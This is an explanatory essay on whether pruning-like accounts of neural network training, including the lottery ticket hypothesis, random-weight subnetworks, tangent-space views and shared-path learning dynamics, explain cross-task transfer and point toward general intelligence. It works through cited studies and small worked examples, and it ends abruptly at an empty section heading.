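# Pruning-like explanations of cross-task transfer in neural networks, and whether they point toward general intelligence

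## Cross-task transfer and the pruning hypothesis

Cross-task transfer is the effect that training a neural network on one task has on how quickly or how well it later learns another. Engineers routinely rely on it when they put a large language model through a long phase of general training before adapting it to a particular job. The two tasks are often obviously related, as with English prose and Python code, but transfer between tasks that seem unrelated needs an explanation.

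Some explanations of cross-task transfer liken training to pruning. On this view, a large network starts with many possible ways of computing an answer, training suppresses the unhelpful ones, and what remains is useful well beyond the training task. A stronger version of this view is that such broad usefulness is a sign of general intelligence or a way to reach it.

### Networks, paths and masks

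A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable numbers, called weights. It takes in numbers, such as pixel brightnesses or codes for words, and passes them through layers of simple units to produce an output. Each unit multiplies the values it receives by weights, adds up the products and applies a fixed rule to the sum, such as replacing negative results with zero. The weights start out random, and training adjusts them by gradient descent. A formula called the loss measures how wrong the outputs are on a set of examples, and calculus gives the direction in which a small change to each weight would lower the loss. Each training step moves every weight slightly in that direction, and a training run may take millions of steps. The usual variant, stochastic gradient descent (SGD), estimates the direction from a small random batch of examples at each step.

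Pretraining is the first, broad phase of training, typically on a huge body of text or images. Fine-tuning is a later, shorter phase that starts from the pretrained weights and trains the network on a particular task. Most of today's language models are transformers, networks designed for sequences in which each position can draw information from the others.

A path, or circuit, is a set of connected weights that carries out one identifiable computation from input to output. A single weight can belong to many paths. A subnetwork is what remains of a network when some of its weights or units are set to zero, and a mask is the list of zeros and ones that marks which weights the subnetwork keeps. *The Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Frankle and Carbin, 2018) writes a network with weights $\theta$ as $f(x;\theta)$ and its subnetwork as $f(x;m\odot\theta)$, where $m$ is the mask and $\odot$ means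 multiplying entry by entry. A network with $n$ weights has $2^n$ possible masks. One of the small networks that Frankle and Carbin trained to read handwritten digits has 266,000 weights, so its number of possible masks is about 80,000 digits long.

Engineers prune a trained network by deliberately deleting weights, usually those of smallest magnitude. This can remove more than 90 per cent of the weights without harming accuracy. Under the pruning hypothesis, ordinary training already does something similar to paths. But a subnetwork is not the same as a path, and it need not appear anywhere in the full network's computation. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis*, a review post on LessWrong, explains that any one unit's output combines the contributions of every subnetwork that includes the unit, generally an exponentially large number. A network may therefore contain an excellent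 subnetwork even though none of its units outputs that subnetwork's answer.

### How researchers measure transfer

Transfer can be measured in several ways. In *Transfer Learning for Reinforcement Learning Domains*, Taylor and Stone (2009) surveyed work on agents that learn from reward and listed five measures: the score before any training on the new task, the final score, the total reward collected during training, the relative gain in that total over learning without transfer, and the time taken to reach a set score. They held that no single measure is enough, because a method may do well on one and poorly on another. For neural networks, most of the evidence is a comparison with training from scratch (from random weights) in training steps, data needed, or final score.

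The number of training steps saved is the easiest measure of transfer to report and often the most impressive. *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* (2018) reports that networks already trained to classify ImageNet, a collection of over a million labelled photographs, needed an average of 1,151 fine-tuning steps to reach a set level of accuracy on new image collections. Networks starting from random weights needed 19,531, seventeen times as many. These figures depend on the threshold, which was 90 per cent of the best odds of a correct answer that any run reached. Taylor and Stone had already criticised such thresholds as potentially arbitrary.

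Pretraining can speed up learning without improving the final network. *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training* (He, Girshick and Dollár, 2018) compared networks trained to find objects in photographs, with and without ImageNet pretraining, over runs of different lengths. After 180,000 steps, the pretrained network scored 40.3 on the standard precision measure and the one trained from scratch scored 36.8. After 540,000 steps, the scores were 41.1 and 41.3. Judged by the shorter run alone, pretraining would have seemed to produce a better detector, but in this case it only sped up training. He and colleagues estimate that the network trained from scratch catches up after roughly as much computation as pretraining and fine-tuning use together. Pretraining therefore saves computation only for someone who already has a pretrained model, such as an engineer who downloads one, which makes the saving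 weaker support for a theory of efficient learning.

Data saved has a cleaner definition. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, pretrained transformers on text and fine-tuned them on Python code. They then asked how much additional Python a network of the same size would have needed, starting from scratch, to reach the same loss. They call this amount the effective data transferred, $D_T$. For a network with 40 million weights and 300,000 characters of Python, $D_T$ came to about a thousand times the Python actually used. Where data are scarce, they found that

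$$D_T = k\,(D_F)^{\alpha}\,N^{\beta}$$

fits well, with $D_F$ the amount of fine-tuning data, $N$ the number of weights, and, for text to Python, $\alpha = 0.18$ and $\beta = 0.38$. Because $\alpha$ is so far below 1, the benefit thins out quickly. Ten times more Python raises the transferred data by only about half, and the ratio of transferred to real data drops to roughly 15 per cent of its former value. With plentiful data the effect can even change sign. Their smallest networks, of a million weights, did better from scratch once they had more than about 100 million characters of Python, and Hernandez and colleagues named this harm from pretraining "ossification".

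A later formula separates what more pretraining can fix from what it cannot. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) models the loss after fine-tuning as

$$L = (A\,p^{-\alpha} + G)\,f^{-\beta} + E$$

where $p$ is the amount of pretraining data, $f$ the amount of fine-tuning data and $E$ the loss that nothing can remove. (The exponents are not those of the earlier formula.) As $p$ grows without limit its term vanishes and $G$, the "transfer gap", remains. If $G$ is large for some pair of tasks, no quantity of pretraining on the one will spare anybody the trouble of collecting data on the other.

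None of these measures identifies what the network carries over, which could be paths or just weights of a convenient size. *Transfusion* (2019), on medical images, includes a control that uses fresh random weights with the same mean and variance as ImageNet-trained ones. Shuffling the trained weights, which keeps their whole distribution but destroys any pattern among them, gave about the same speed of learning as matching the mean and variance alone. Any further speed-up would then have to come from correlations between weights. Paths depend on such correlations, because a path is a set of weights that work together. An experiment without this kind of control can establish transfer but still leave open whether paths contributed to it.

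### The puzzle of 2021 and 2022

Prose and code overlap, so transfer between them is not very surprising. Transfer from text to tasks that don't involve language is harder to explain. In *Pretrained Transformers as Universal Computation Engines*, Lu, Abbeel and colleagues (2021) froze nearly all the weights of GPT-2, a language model pretrained on text, and had it classify images and protein sequences. In *Can Wikipedia Help Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, Reid, Yamada and Gu (2022) reported that a transformer pretrained on Wikipedia learned simulated robot control from recorded attempts three to six times faster than one without that pretraining.

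In *Transformer language models are doing something more general*, a short LessWrong post of 3 August marked "speculative", Numendil (2022) drew two propositions from four papers. These were the papers by Lu and colleagues and by Reid and colleagues, one on the robustness of pretrained transformers to unfamiliar data, and one from DeepMind that imitates statistical features of language with images. The first proposition is that well-trained transformers, whatever their task, occupy "the same relatively small subspace of parameter space", where each point in parameter space is one possible setting of the weights. The second is that a training run from scratch spends most of its steps reaching this region and relatively few on the task itself. Numendil thought that together these imply a sparser and far more efficient architecture inside today's models, "trying to get out".

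The post doesn't mention pruning. A commenter, michaelklachko, made the connection in a reply containing only the title of Frankle and Carbin's paper and a link to it. The connection is natural but looser than it looks. A pruned network does occupy a small part of parameter space, since every masked weight is exactly zero. But a small subspace can also lie at an angle to the axes, and then every weight may be far from zero and every path in use. In *The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis*, Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues (2025) extracted subspaces of this second kind from more than 1,200 models, with directions that mix many weights. Both of Numendil's propositions could therefore be true of networks in which training had pruned nothing.

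The pruning picture is older than the post. Frankle and Carbin had found subnetworks that could train well alone from their original starting weights, and they added what they called an untested conjecture that SGD "seeks out and trains a subset of well-initialized weights". In *Does the lottery ticket hypothesis suggest the scaling hypothesis?*, a question on the AI Alignment Forum, Kokotajlo (2020) summarized the idea: an untrained network contains a subnetwork already decent at the task, and during training "that sub-network is reinforced and all other sub-networks are dampened".

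Daniel Filan replied in the thread that he did not think the evidence went that far. Kokotajlo argued that the good subnetwork at the start and the one at the end must be the same, because researchers find the first by rewinding the second (resetting its weights to their starting values). For the two to differ, training would have to destroy one and build another in exactly the same place. Filan answered that he expected exactly this, since the weights in a subnetwork change in response to all the weights around them. He also pointed out that the rewound subnetwork in the original experiments is easy to train but performs badly until someone trains it. Kokotajlo accepted the correction and edited the question to say that the summary went beyond the evidence.

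*Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* repeats the wording after its withdrawal, with partial approval, but adds that the subnetwork gets a great deal of training besides any reinforcement. A comment below that post describes the common theme of this family of explanations as "a selection process rather than a construction process". Whether that contrast holds is an empirical question, and testing it requires breaking the hypothesis into separate claims.

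### The claims and what would count against them

Candidates claim: useful paths exist in the network, at least in rough form, before training.

Removal claim: training works mainly by suppressing the other paths, not by building new ones.

Transfer claim: the surviving paths help on tasks the network was not trained on.

Generality claim: transfer of this kind is evidence of general intelligence, or a route to it.

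The pruning hypothesis consists of the candidates, removal and transfer claims. The generality claim is a separate inference from it, so someone could accept the hypothesis and reject the inference.

A network contains so many subnetworks that it would be surprising if none had any merit, so the candidates claim is informative only if it includes a comparison. It fails if the supposed candidates do no better than randomly chosen subnetworks of the same size, or if they become good only after training has begun. Both remain possible. *Dual Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2022) offers a procedure for turning randomly chosen subnetworks into ones that train well, which makes the candidates look less special. *Lottery Tickets on a Data Diet* (2022) notes that subnetworks able to match the full network are not known to exist in general at random initialisation, although researchers do find them after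 the full network has been trained briefly.

A path that computes something at the end of training that no path computed at the start would be strong evidence against the removal claim. A cruder test is to apply the trained network's mask to the untrained weights and change nothing else. If removal accounts for most of what training achieves, the masked network should already perform the task fairly well. If it performs badly, the surviving weights must have changed during training in ways that matter.

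Testing the transfer claim requires a second task and a fair baseline. If the subnetwork that survives pruning on one task learns another no faster than a random subnetwork with the same number of weights, or than a network whose weights merely have the right scale, then any benefit from pretraining did not come from the surviving paths. Success between similar tasks, such as two collections of photographs, would support the claim only for similar tasks.

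The generality claim is the hardest to test because people define general intelligence so differently. If it is true, transfer should at least reach widely different tasks, and a network should get better at learning new things as it trains. The claim would be weaker if transfer faded as tasks became less similar, if a network lost its ability to learn new tasks as it discarded paths, or if something nobody would call intelligent, such as the scale of the weights, gave the same benefit.

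### Selection, suppression and construction in a network of three paths

A network small enough to work by hand shows what the removal claim does and does not say. It has two inputs, $x$ and $y$, each either $+1$ or $-1$, and the four combinations are equally common. Its output is the sum of three paths:

$$\text{output} = v_1\,x + v_2\,y + v_3\,xy$$

Path 1 passes on the first input and path 2 the second. Path 3 multiplies them, which gives $+1$ when the inputs agree and $-1$ when they differ. The output weights $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$ set how much each path contributes. The task is to report whether the inputs agree, so the correct answer is $xy$. All three output weights start at 1. With both inputs at $+1$ the network therefore outputs 3, when the answer is 1. Taking the loss as half the average squared error, and using the fact that $x$, $y$ and $xy$ are uncorrelated over the four cases,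 one gets

$$L = \tfrac{1}{2}\left[v_1^2 + v_2^2 + (v_3-1)^2\right]$$

which is 1 at the start.

Selection switches paths off and changes nothing else. Applying the mask $(0,0,1)$ to the output weights switches off paths 1 and 2, and the loss falls from 1 to 0 in one step because path 3 already computed the correct output.

Suppression reaches the same result gradually. Gradient descent with a step size of 0.1 multiplies $v_1$ and $v_2$ by 0.9 at every step and leaves $v_3$ unchanged. After 22 steps, both unwanted weights are below 0.1 and the loss is below 0.01. Paths 1 and 2 still exist but contribute little. A weaker kind of suppression occurs if all three output weights start at 0.01. The weight on path 3 then grows nearly a hundredfold, while the other two never grow. The useful path existed before training in this case too, but training mostly amplified it, and there was little to remove.

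Construction changes what a path computes. Let $v_1$ and $v_2$ be 0 and $v_3$ be 1, and give path 3 two inner weights, $p$ and $q$, so that it computes $px + q\,xy$. At the start, $p = 1$ and $q = 0$, so path 3 is a copy of path 1 and nothing in the network detects agreement. Gradient descent then adjusts $p$ and $q$ with the same step size. The loss is $\tfrac{1}{2}[p^2 + (q-1)^2]$, which again starts at 1. At each step, $p$ shrinks by a tenth and $q$ moves a tenth of the remaining distance to 1, so path 3 soon becomes an agreement detector.

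The loss after $t$ steps is $0.81^t$ in both the suppression run (from output weights of 1) and the construction run, and both runs approach the same network. We therefore can't tell which process took place from the learning curve or the finished network. To distinguish them, we have to look inside the network at the start and follow its paths through training. Real networks change inner and outer weights together, so we should expect a mixture of suppression and construction.

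A defender of the removal claim could divide path 3 more finely, into a path $px$ and a path $q\,xy$, so that construction becomes suppression of one and growth of the other. This reply is correct, but it exposes a weakness in the hypothesis, because with a fine enough division almost any change to a network can be described as selection among paths. The removal claim is definite only if testers fix the division into paths before seeing the result. Also, a path whose weight is exactly zero is a poor example of one that exists "in rough form".

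The same network can also show both positive and negative transfer. Suppose training on the first task has left the output weights at $(0,0,1)$, and all three can still change. If the new task is to output $2xy$, gradient descent brings the loss below 0.01 in 19 steps, compared with 24 from the original weights $(1,1,1)$. If the new task is to output $x + y$, it takes 24 steps after training on the first task and 19 from the original weights. If a mask permanently holds paths 1 and 2 at zero, the loss on $x + y$ cannot fall below 1. Path 3 survived because the first task needed it, but that alone is no reason to expect the next task to need it.

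## Useful paths in a network before training

If engineers prune most of a trained network's weights, give the rest new random values and retrain it, the smaller network usually learns more slowly and ends up less accurate. Frankle and Carbin found a way to avoid this problem, and their experiment is the main source of the idea that useful paths exist before training.

### Winning tickets

Their procedure has five steps.

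1. Give a network random starting weights and record them.
2. Train it.
3. Delete the weights of smallest magnitude, typically 20 per cent of those left.
4. Rewind the surviving weights to their recorded starting values.
5. Train this subnetwork alone, and compare it with the full network and with the same subnetwork given fresh random weights.

Repeating steps 2 to 4 many times leads to smaller successful subnetworks than pruning once. Suppose the full network, with starting weights $\theta_0$, reaches its lowest loss on held-out examples at training step $j$, with accuracy $a$. A winning ticket is a mask $m$ that keeps only a small fraction of the weights, and whose subnetwork $m\odot\theta_0$ reaches its own lowest held-out loss at a training step $j' \le j$, with accuracy $a' \ge a$.

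On MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, the network with 266,000 weights learned faster as it shrank. With 21 per cent of its weights left, it reached its lowest held-out loss 38 per cent earlier than the full network. Accuracy was about 0.3 percentage points higher than the full network's with 13.5 per cent of the weights left, and fell back to the full network's level only at 3.6 per cent. With new random weights, the 21 per cent subnetwork took two and a half times as long to learn as the winning ticket and was half a percentage point less accurate. The gains were larger on CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten classes, where the best subnetworks learned up to 3.5 times faster than the full networks with about 9 per cent of the weights.

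The comparison with fresh weights shows that the mask alone doesn't explain a ticket's success, at least in these small networks. But for VGG-19, an image classifier with 20 million weights, Frankle and Carbin confirmed an earlier finding that engineers could delete up to 80 per cent of the weights, randomise the rest and still match the full network. The original starting values made a difference only under more severe pruning.

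Frankle and Carbin found that the weights in a winning ticket move further during training than the other weights do, so the ticket's advantage is not that its weights start close to their final values. A winning ticket is therefore a subnetwork in a good position to learn. This is too little to support the candidates claim, because such a subnetwork need not contain a rough version of the finished computation.

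The lottery ticket hypothesis states only that such subnetworks exist. The lottery ticket conjecture is that, when the full network is trained, gradient descent finds and trains a subset of well-initialised weights. This would explain why large networks are easier to train, since they contain more such subsets. The experiments support the hypothesis but don't test the conjecture, because they train the ticket with all other weights held at zero. The pruning hypothesis is about ordinary training, so it depends on something like the conjecture.

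### Rewinding to a point after the start

With this procedure, Frankle and Carbin found no winning tickets at the usual step size in two larger image classifiers, VGG-19 and ResNet-18. Gradually increasing the step size from zero let them find winning tickets in VGG-19. In ResNet-18, this helped only at smaller step sizes, and no setting they tried produced a winning ticket at the usual one.

*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (2019) got further by changing step 4. The researchers rewound the surviving weights to their values early in training, rather than at the start. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* puts this point between 1 and 7 per cent of the way through training. In a run of 100,000 steps, the full network would already have trained for 1,000 to 7,000 steps.

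*Linear Mode Connectivity and the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* offers an explanation based on the randomness of training. Two copies of a network start with identical weights and are trained on the same data in different random orders. If the loss stays low all along the straight line between their final weights, the network was already stable when the copies split. Subnetworks reached full accuracy only if they were stable in this sense. Small MNIST networks were stable from the start, but large ImageNet classifiers became stable only after some training.

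This counts against the candidates claim for large networks, because it suggests that the good subnetworks become good after training has begun. However, in *Towards Understanding Iterative Magnitude Pruning*, Maene, Li and Moens (2021) were able to rewind large networks all the way to the start by using a more stable training method. They did not think this vindicated the claim, because their further experiments suggested that a ticket retrains to the same region of parameter space. They concluded that nobody could have found these tickets without first training the full network. If so, the mask carries information from the end of training back to the beginning, and the ticket's success is poor evidence that anything useful was there before training.

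*Find A Winning Sign* (2025) describes a later variant of the procedure, learning rate rewinding, which keeps the trained weights instead of returning them to their starting values and resets only the learning rate schedule. This may be a good way to make small networks, but it doesn't test the candidates claim.

### Masks over random weights

In *Deconstructing Lottery Tickets*, Zhou, Lan and colleagues (2019) studied what the mask and the starting weights each contribute. Replacing the starting value of each surviving weight with a constant of the same sign worked as well as exact rewinding, whereas constants with random signs did worse. So only the signs of a ticket's starting weights seem to matter.

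Zhou and colleagues then froze the deleted weights at their starting values instead of setting them to zero. If these weights were unimportant, this should have worked as well, but the network usually did markedly worse. They suspected that pruning by magnitude tends to delete weights that were already moving towards zero. To test this, they set a deleted weight to zero only if it had shrunk during training, and otherwise froze it at its starting value. This rule matched ordinary pruning when few weights were deleted and beat it when many were. Applying the rule to the surviving weights too worked better still. As controls, they set an equal number of randomly chosen deleted weights to zero, which did worse, and then those that had grown, which did even worse. A mask therefore moves many weights in the direction training was moving them, and in that sense masking is a form of training.

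A mask alone should therefore improve an untrained network, and it did. Applying Frankle and Carbin's mask to the untrained digit network raised accuracy from about 10 per cent, which is chance, to nearly 40 per cent. A mask that also required each surviving weight to have kept its sign during training reached about 80 per cent. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* points out that a simple linear classifier does better, at 88 per cent.

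These masks were by-products of training the weights, but Zhou and colleagues also trained masks directly. They gave each weight a probability of staying in the network and adjusted the probabilities by gradient descent, while the weights stayed at their random values. The table gives their best test accuracies, in per cent. "Rescaled" means they enlarged the remaining weights in each layer to make up for the missing ones.

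| Network and data | Mask taken from a trained network | Learned mask | Learned mask, rescaled | Trained weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 79.3 | 95.3 | 97.8 | 97.7 |
| 2 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 22.3 | 64.4 | 65.0 | 69.2 |
| 4 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 23.7 | 65.4 | 71.7 | 75.4 |
| 6 convolutional layers, CIFAR-10 | 24.0 | 65.3 | 76.3 | 78.3 |

The learned masks show that random networks contain good subnetworks, some almost as accurate as the trained network. The masks taken from trained networks do far worse, especially on photographs. Ordinary training must therefore have changed the surviving weights in ways that affect accuracy, and it probably did not work by finding the subnetworks the learned masks pick out.

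Ramanujan, Wortsman and colleagues (2019) obtained similar results on ImageNet in *What's Hidden in a Randomly Weighted Neural Network?* Their method gives every weight a score and keeps the highest-scoring weights in each layer. Gradient descent adjusts every score, so a discarded weight can return. In a widened version of ResNet-50, a standard image classifier, they found a subnetwork of 20.6 million random weights that classified 73.3 per cent of test images correctly. ResNet-34, a smaller classifier, reaches the same accuracy with 21.8 million trained weights. The full widened network reaches 78.1 per cent with 69 million trained weights.

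The result depends on the distribution of the random weights. Reaching 73.3 per cent accuracy required weights that were all the same size within a layer and differed only in sign. With weights from the usual bell-shaped distribution, accuracy fell to 67.95 per cent. The subnetwork's accuracy also rose with the width of the random network, even when the number of weights kept was fixed, as we should expect if a wider network simply gives the search more combinations to try. On CIFAR-10, keeping between 30 and 70 per cent of the weights worked best, roughly where the number of possible subnetworks is greatest.

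Transformers with random weights also contain subnetworks that perform well. In *What's Hidden in a One-layer Randomly Weighted Transformer?*, Shen, Yao and colleagues (2021) reused a single layer of random weights several times, with a different mask each time. On two standard translation tests, the masked networks scored 29.45 and 17.29 on BLEU, a measure of overlap with human translations. Adding fixed, pretrained word embeddings raised the scores to 34.14 and 25.24, which were 98 and 92 per cent of the scores of fully trained transformers.

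All these networks are "untrained" only in that their weights never change. Choosing the mask takes labelled data and gradient descent, which Ramanujan and colleagues ran for 100 passes through the data. The information about what a dog looks like could have come from that process rather than from the random weights.

### Why a good mask exists

*Proving the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* (Malach, Yehudai and colleagues, 2020) gave the first proof that a large enough random network contains a good subnetwork for any given task. It shows that, for any target network with bounded weights, a sufficiently wide random network with twice as many layers can almost always be pruned to a close copy of the target.

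Each connection in the target network multiplies its input $x$ by a weight $w$. The random network has an extra layer here, which gives it many two-step routes from input to output, each multiplying $x$ by the product of two random weights. Because the units apply $\sigma$, which replaces negative numbers with zero, positive and negative inputs need separate routes. The identity $wx=\sigma(wx)-\sigma(-wx)$ combines the two halves. For each half, Malach and colleagues keep one route whose product is close to the required value and delete the others. Doing this for every connection, with small enough errors, copies the whole network.

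This proof requires a very wide random network. The chance that a random number falls within $\epsilon$ of a target is roughly proportional to $\epsilon$, so keeping the error below one millionth requires on the order of a million routes per connection.

Pensia, Nagle and colleagues (2020), in *Optimal Lottery Tickets via SubsetSum*, made the proof far more economical by keeping several routes and adding them up. Suppose that the target weight is 0.37 and the random numbers on offer are 0.62, −0.41, 0.15, −0.23 and 0.88. The closest single number is 0.15, which misses by 0.22. But 0.62, −0.41 and 0.15 add up to 0.36, which misses by only 0.01. Five numbers offer $2^5 = 32$ subsets, ten offer 1,024 and twenty offer more than a million. Since each extra number doubles the choice, the number of random values $X_1,\dots,X_n$ needed to find a subset $S$ with

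$$\left|\,w-\sum_{i\in S}X_i\,\right|\le\epsilon$$

grows only as $\log(1/\epsilon)$. For a target network with $l$ layers of $d$ units each, a random network of width about $d\log(dl/\epsilon)$ is wide enough, up to a constant factor. Pensia and colleagues also proved that for networks of two layers one can't do much better.

The theorem is stronger than the candidates claim requires, which makes it less helpful. With high probability, a single random network contains close copies of all target networks of the given size at once, including a good dog recogniser and a network that gets every answer wrong. So the presence of a good subnetwork is not evidence of anything special about the task, the data or the starting weights. Most of the information is in the choice of mask. If the five random numbers were replaced with 1/2, 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and 1/32, keeping 1/4 and 1/8 would give 0.375. In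 general, the mask would be the target written in binary, and few people would say that the fractions already contained the answer.

The theorem also doesn't show that gradient descent finds the subnetwork. Malach and colleagues prove that, under standard assumptions, no efficient algorithm can find the best mask for every possible set of data. But finding the best weights is just as hard in the worst case, and gradient descent often finds good ones anyway, so their result doesn't settle the matter. The small example is more informative, because gradient descent solves the problem there without selecting the excellent subnetwork that already exists. If the output is the sum of all five routes, the network multiplies $x$ by 1.01 when it should multiply by 0.37. Each weight affects the sum in the same way, so the derivative of the loss is the same for all five. Gradient descent therefore lowers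 every weight by 0.128, which brings the sum to exactly 0.37. It never favours the subnetwork's weights, 0.62, −0.41 and 0.15, or suppresses the other two.

The result also depends on deleting individual weights. Malach and colleagues show that deleting whole units from a network with one hidden layer is much weaker. It achieves no more than training the output weights on top of fixed random units, and that method can't efficiently imitate even a single unit with well-chosen weights. Deleting whole units doesn't change what the remaining units compute, as deleting some of their incoming weights would. Random networks therefore contain far fewer useful paths if those paths must consist of units that already compute the right function in the full network.

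### Candidates in an unpruned network

Unpruned random networks would provide better evidence for the candidates claim. In *Algorithmic Capabilities of Random Transformers*, Zhong and Andreas (2024) left all the inner weights of a transformer at their random starting values and trained only the embeddings, the tables that turn symbols into numbers on the way in and back into symbols on the way out. These networks could do modular arithmetic, add decimal numbers, check whether brackets balance and look up items seen earlier in a sequence. Because the inner weights never changed, something usable for simple algorithms like these does seem to exist before training, though the embeddings still had to learn how to reach it. The results tell us little about whether random networks also contain usable dog recognisers.

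Width seems to help because a wider network is more likely to include units that start with useful weights. In *Pareto Frontiers in Neural Feature Learning*, Edelman and colleagues (2023) studied the task of deciding whether a few relevant bits, hidden among many irrelevant ones, contain an odd or even number of ones. Units whose starting weights happen to favour the relevant bits learn the task from fewer examples.

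An invented case shows how quickly luck runs out. Suppose that there are 50 input bits, that 3 of them matter, and that each unit reads 10 bits at random. The chance that a unit reads all 3 relevant bits is

$$\frac{10\cdot 9\cdot 8}{50\cdot 49\cdot 48}\approx 0.006.$$

A layer of 100 units has a 46 per cent chance of including at least one such unit, and a layer of 1,000 is almost certain to. If 6 bits matter, the chance for each unit drops to about 1 in 76,000, and even a layer of 1,000 will probably have none. Random networks may well contain edge detectors for images, but detectors for anything as complicated as a dog are much less likely. In the parity task, the lucky unit is like a winning ticket in that it starts out well placed to learn the answer but does not yet compute it.

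### Functions that random transformers almost never compute

For some functions, a transformer appears to contain no candidate paths before training. *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions* (Kövér, Butoi and colleagues, 2026) examines functions that take a string of $N$ bits and return yes or no. A function's sensitivity on a given string is the number of bits that would change the answer if flipped on their own. Parity, which returns yes when the number of ones is even, has sensitivity $N$ on every string because flipping any bit changes the answer. Majority, which returns yes when there are more ones than zeros, has sensitivity zero on most strings because a single bit matters only when the counts are nearly equal.

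Transformers can compute parity in principle, and *Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) cites an explicit two-layer construction by Chiang and Cholak. In practice, transformers fail to learn it, and Kövér and colleagues offer a reason. A transformer combines information from different positions by taking weighted averages, so in a long string of $N$ bits, each bit has an influence of only about $1/N$ on the final answer. Layer normalisation can amplify such small differences because it divides the values at each position by their spread, but only if the spread is close to zero, which requires very finely tuned weights.

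Kövér and colleagues prove that random weights almost never have this property. With probability 1, a random transformer with $L$ layers of width $D$ has at least

$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L}-5}$$

strings of sensitivity zero, once $N$ is large enough. Parity has none, so for long inputs the weights that compute it occupy a region of zero volume, like a line drawn on a dartboard. This is a real bias of the architecture. A function picked at random from all yes-or-no functions on long strings has about a 37 per cent chance of having no strings of sensitivity zero. The theorem doesn't conflict with the one about pruning, which lets the random network grow with the precision required, whereas here the network stays fixed while the input grows.

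The main weakness of this evidence is that the theorem applies only to sufficiently long inputs, and nobody knows how long they must be. The theorem also rules out the function that returns the first bit, because flipping that bit always changes the output. But in experiments by Kövér and colleagues, transformers reliably learned this function at moderate lengths. They also learned majority, but failed on parity. Finally, the theorem covers random weights, not trained ones, although the bias towards low sensitivity persisted after training.

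So the candidates claim can't be true of every task a transformer might face. But the failure on parity fits a weaker version, in which training succeeds mainly when the random network already contains something suitable.

### Wentworth's tangent-space version

John Wentworth has proposed a version of the hypothesis that does without subnetworks. *Understanding the Lottery Ticket Hypothesis* discusses it, and Wentworth explains it further in the comments. He starts from the finding that in very large networks each weight changes only slightly during training. The network then behaves almost as if its output depended on the weights in a straight line:

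$$f(x;\theta_0+\Delta\theta)\approx f(x;\theta_0)+\Delta\theta\cdot\frac{\partial f}{\partial\theta}(x;\theta_0)$$

Here $\Delta\theta$ is the list of changes to all the weights. Each list gives a function of the input $x$, and the set of all these functions is the tangent space. Wentworth treats every function in this space as a candidate, and training as choosing one that fits the data.

This definition allows many more candidates than the earlier ones. In the three-path example of construction, path 3 computes $px+q\,xy$ and starts with $p=1$ and $q=0$. Nothing in that network initially detects whether the inputs agree. But the derivative of the output with respect to $q$ is $xy$, which is the agreement detector, so the detector is in the tangent space from the start. Under this definition, training therefore selects the detector rather than constructing it. (Harmful functions could also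 be in the tangent space from the start, which is a worry for AI safety.) However, "existing before training" now means only that a suitable change to the weights would produce the function.

This version probably fits large language models poorly. If the linear approximation were exact, training would not change the function each unit computes, so the approximation can't explain how units come to respond to inputs they didn't respond to at the start. These linear approximations generally perform somewhat worse than the networks themselves, and researchers have mostly tested them on fairly easy problems.

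Another objection, that text contains some patterns far more often than others, doesn't refute the linear picture. The gradient at the start would mainly reflect the common patterns, so a single step along it could not fit the rare ones as well. But training takes many steps even in a linear model, and as the errors on common patterns shrink, the rare ones come to dominate the gradient.

An exactly linear model also leaves out one of the main ways earlier training might help a network learn a new task. Its derivatives never change, so training on one task doesn't change the directions available for the next. Pretraining could still help by moving the network's outputs closer to the new answers, but it could not make the network correct a given error any faster.

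## How gradient descent favours paths shared between tasks

Even if a random network contains useful paths, the transfer claim still needs a reason why paths that survive training on one task should help with another, since gradient descent does not optimize for later tasks. Saxe, Sodhani and Lewallen give the most precise one in *The Neural Race Reduction* (2022), where they show that, in a certain kind of network, a weight used for many tasks learns faster than one used for few, so paths shared between tasks end up contributing most to the network's output.

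### The gated network and the routing task

Saxe and colleagues studied gated deep linear networks. Each unit adds up its weighted inputs, and gates switch parts of the network on or off for each example. With the gates fixed, the output is a linear function of the input. But the gates can be set differently for different examples, so the network can compute nonlinear functions.

In the routing task, the network has $M$ separate banks of input units (input domains) and $M$ separate banks of output units (output domains). In each example, it must take an item from one input domain and deliver the correct answer to one output domain, ignoring the rest. An item's correct answer is the same on all $M^2$ routes from an input domain to an output domain. Training covers only $K$ output domains for each input domain, so the other routes can be used to test transfer.

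A signal passes through the weights of its input domain, then weights shared by all routes, then the weights of its output domain. With $M = 7$ and $K = 4$, there are 49 routes, of which 28 are trained. Each domain's set of input or output weights serves 4 trained routes, and the shared weights serve all 28. If the trained routes are equally common, each input or output set is used for a seventh of the examples, and the shared weights are used for all of them.

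Gradient descent adds up the corrections from every trained path through a weight, so the shared weights learn faster. To work out how much faster, Saxe and colleagues reduced the network to a few numbers for each independent pattern in the data. Let $B_1$ be the strength with which the outer weights transmit a pattern, assuming that all of them start equal, and let $B_2$ be the strength of the shared weights. Then

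$$\tau\frac{dB_1}{dt}=\frac{1}{M}B_2B_1\left[S-B_2B_1^2D\right]$$

$$\tau\frac{dB_2}{dt}=B_1^2\left[S-B_2B_1^2D\right]$$

Here $S$ measures how strongly the pattern in the inputs correlates with the correct answers, $D$ measures how much the inputs vary along that pattern, and $\tau$ sets the pace of learning. A signal passes through two outer sets of weights and one shared set, so the path has strength $B_2B_1^2$. The bracket is the remaining error, which reaches zero when this strength equals $S/D$. The factor $1/M = K/(KM)$ is the fraction of examples that use a given outer weight.

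Multiplying the first equation by $2MB_1$ and the second by $2B_2$ makes their right-hand sides identical, so $MB_1^2-B_2^2$ stays constant throughout training. If all the weights start near zero, this constant is close to zero, and $B_2$ approaches $\sqrt{M}\,B_1$. For $M = 7$ and a target strength $S/D$ of 1, training ends when $\sqrt{7}\,B_1^3=1$, which gives $B_1\approx0.72$ and $B_2\approx1.91$. The shared weights grow about 2.6 times as much as the outer ones.

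### Shared paths against dedicated ones

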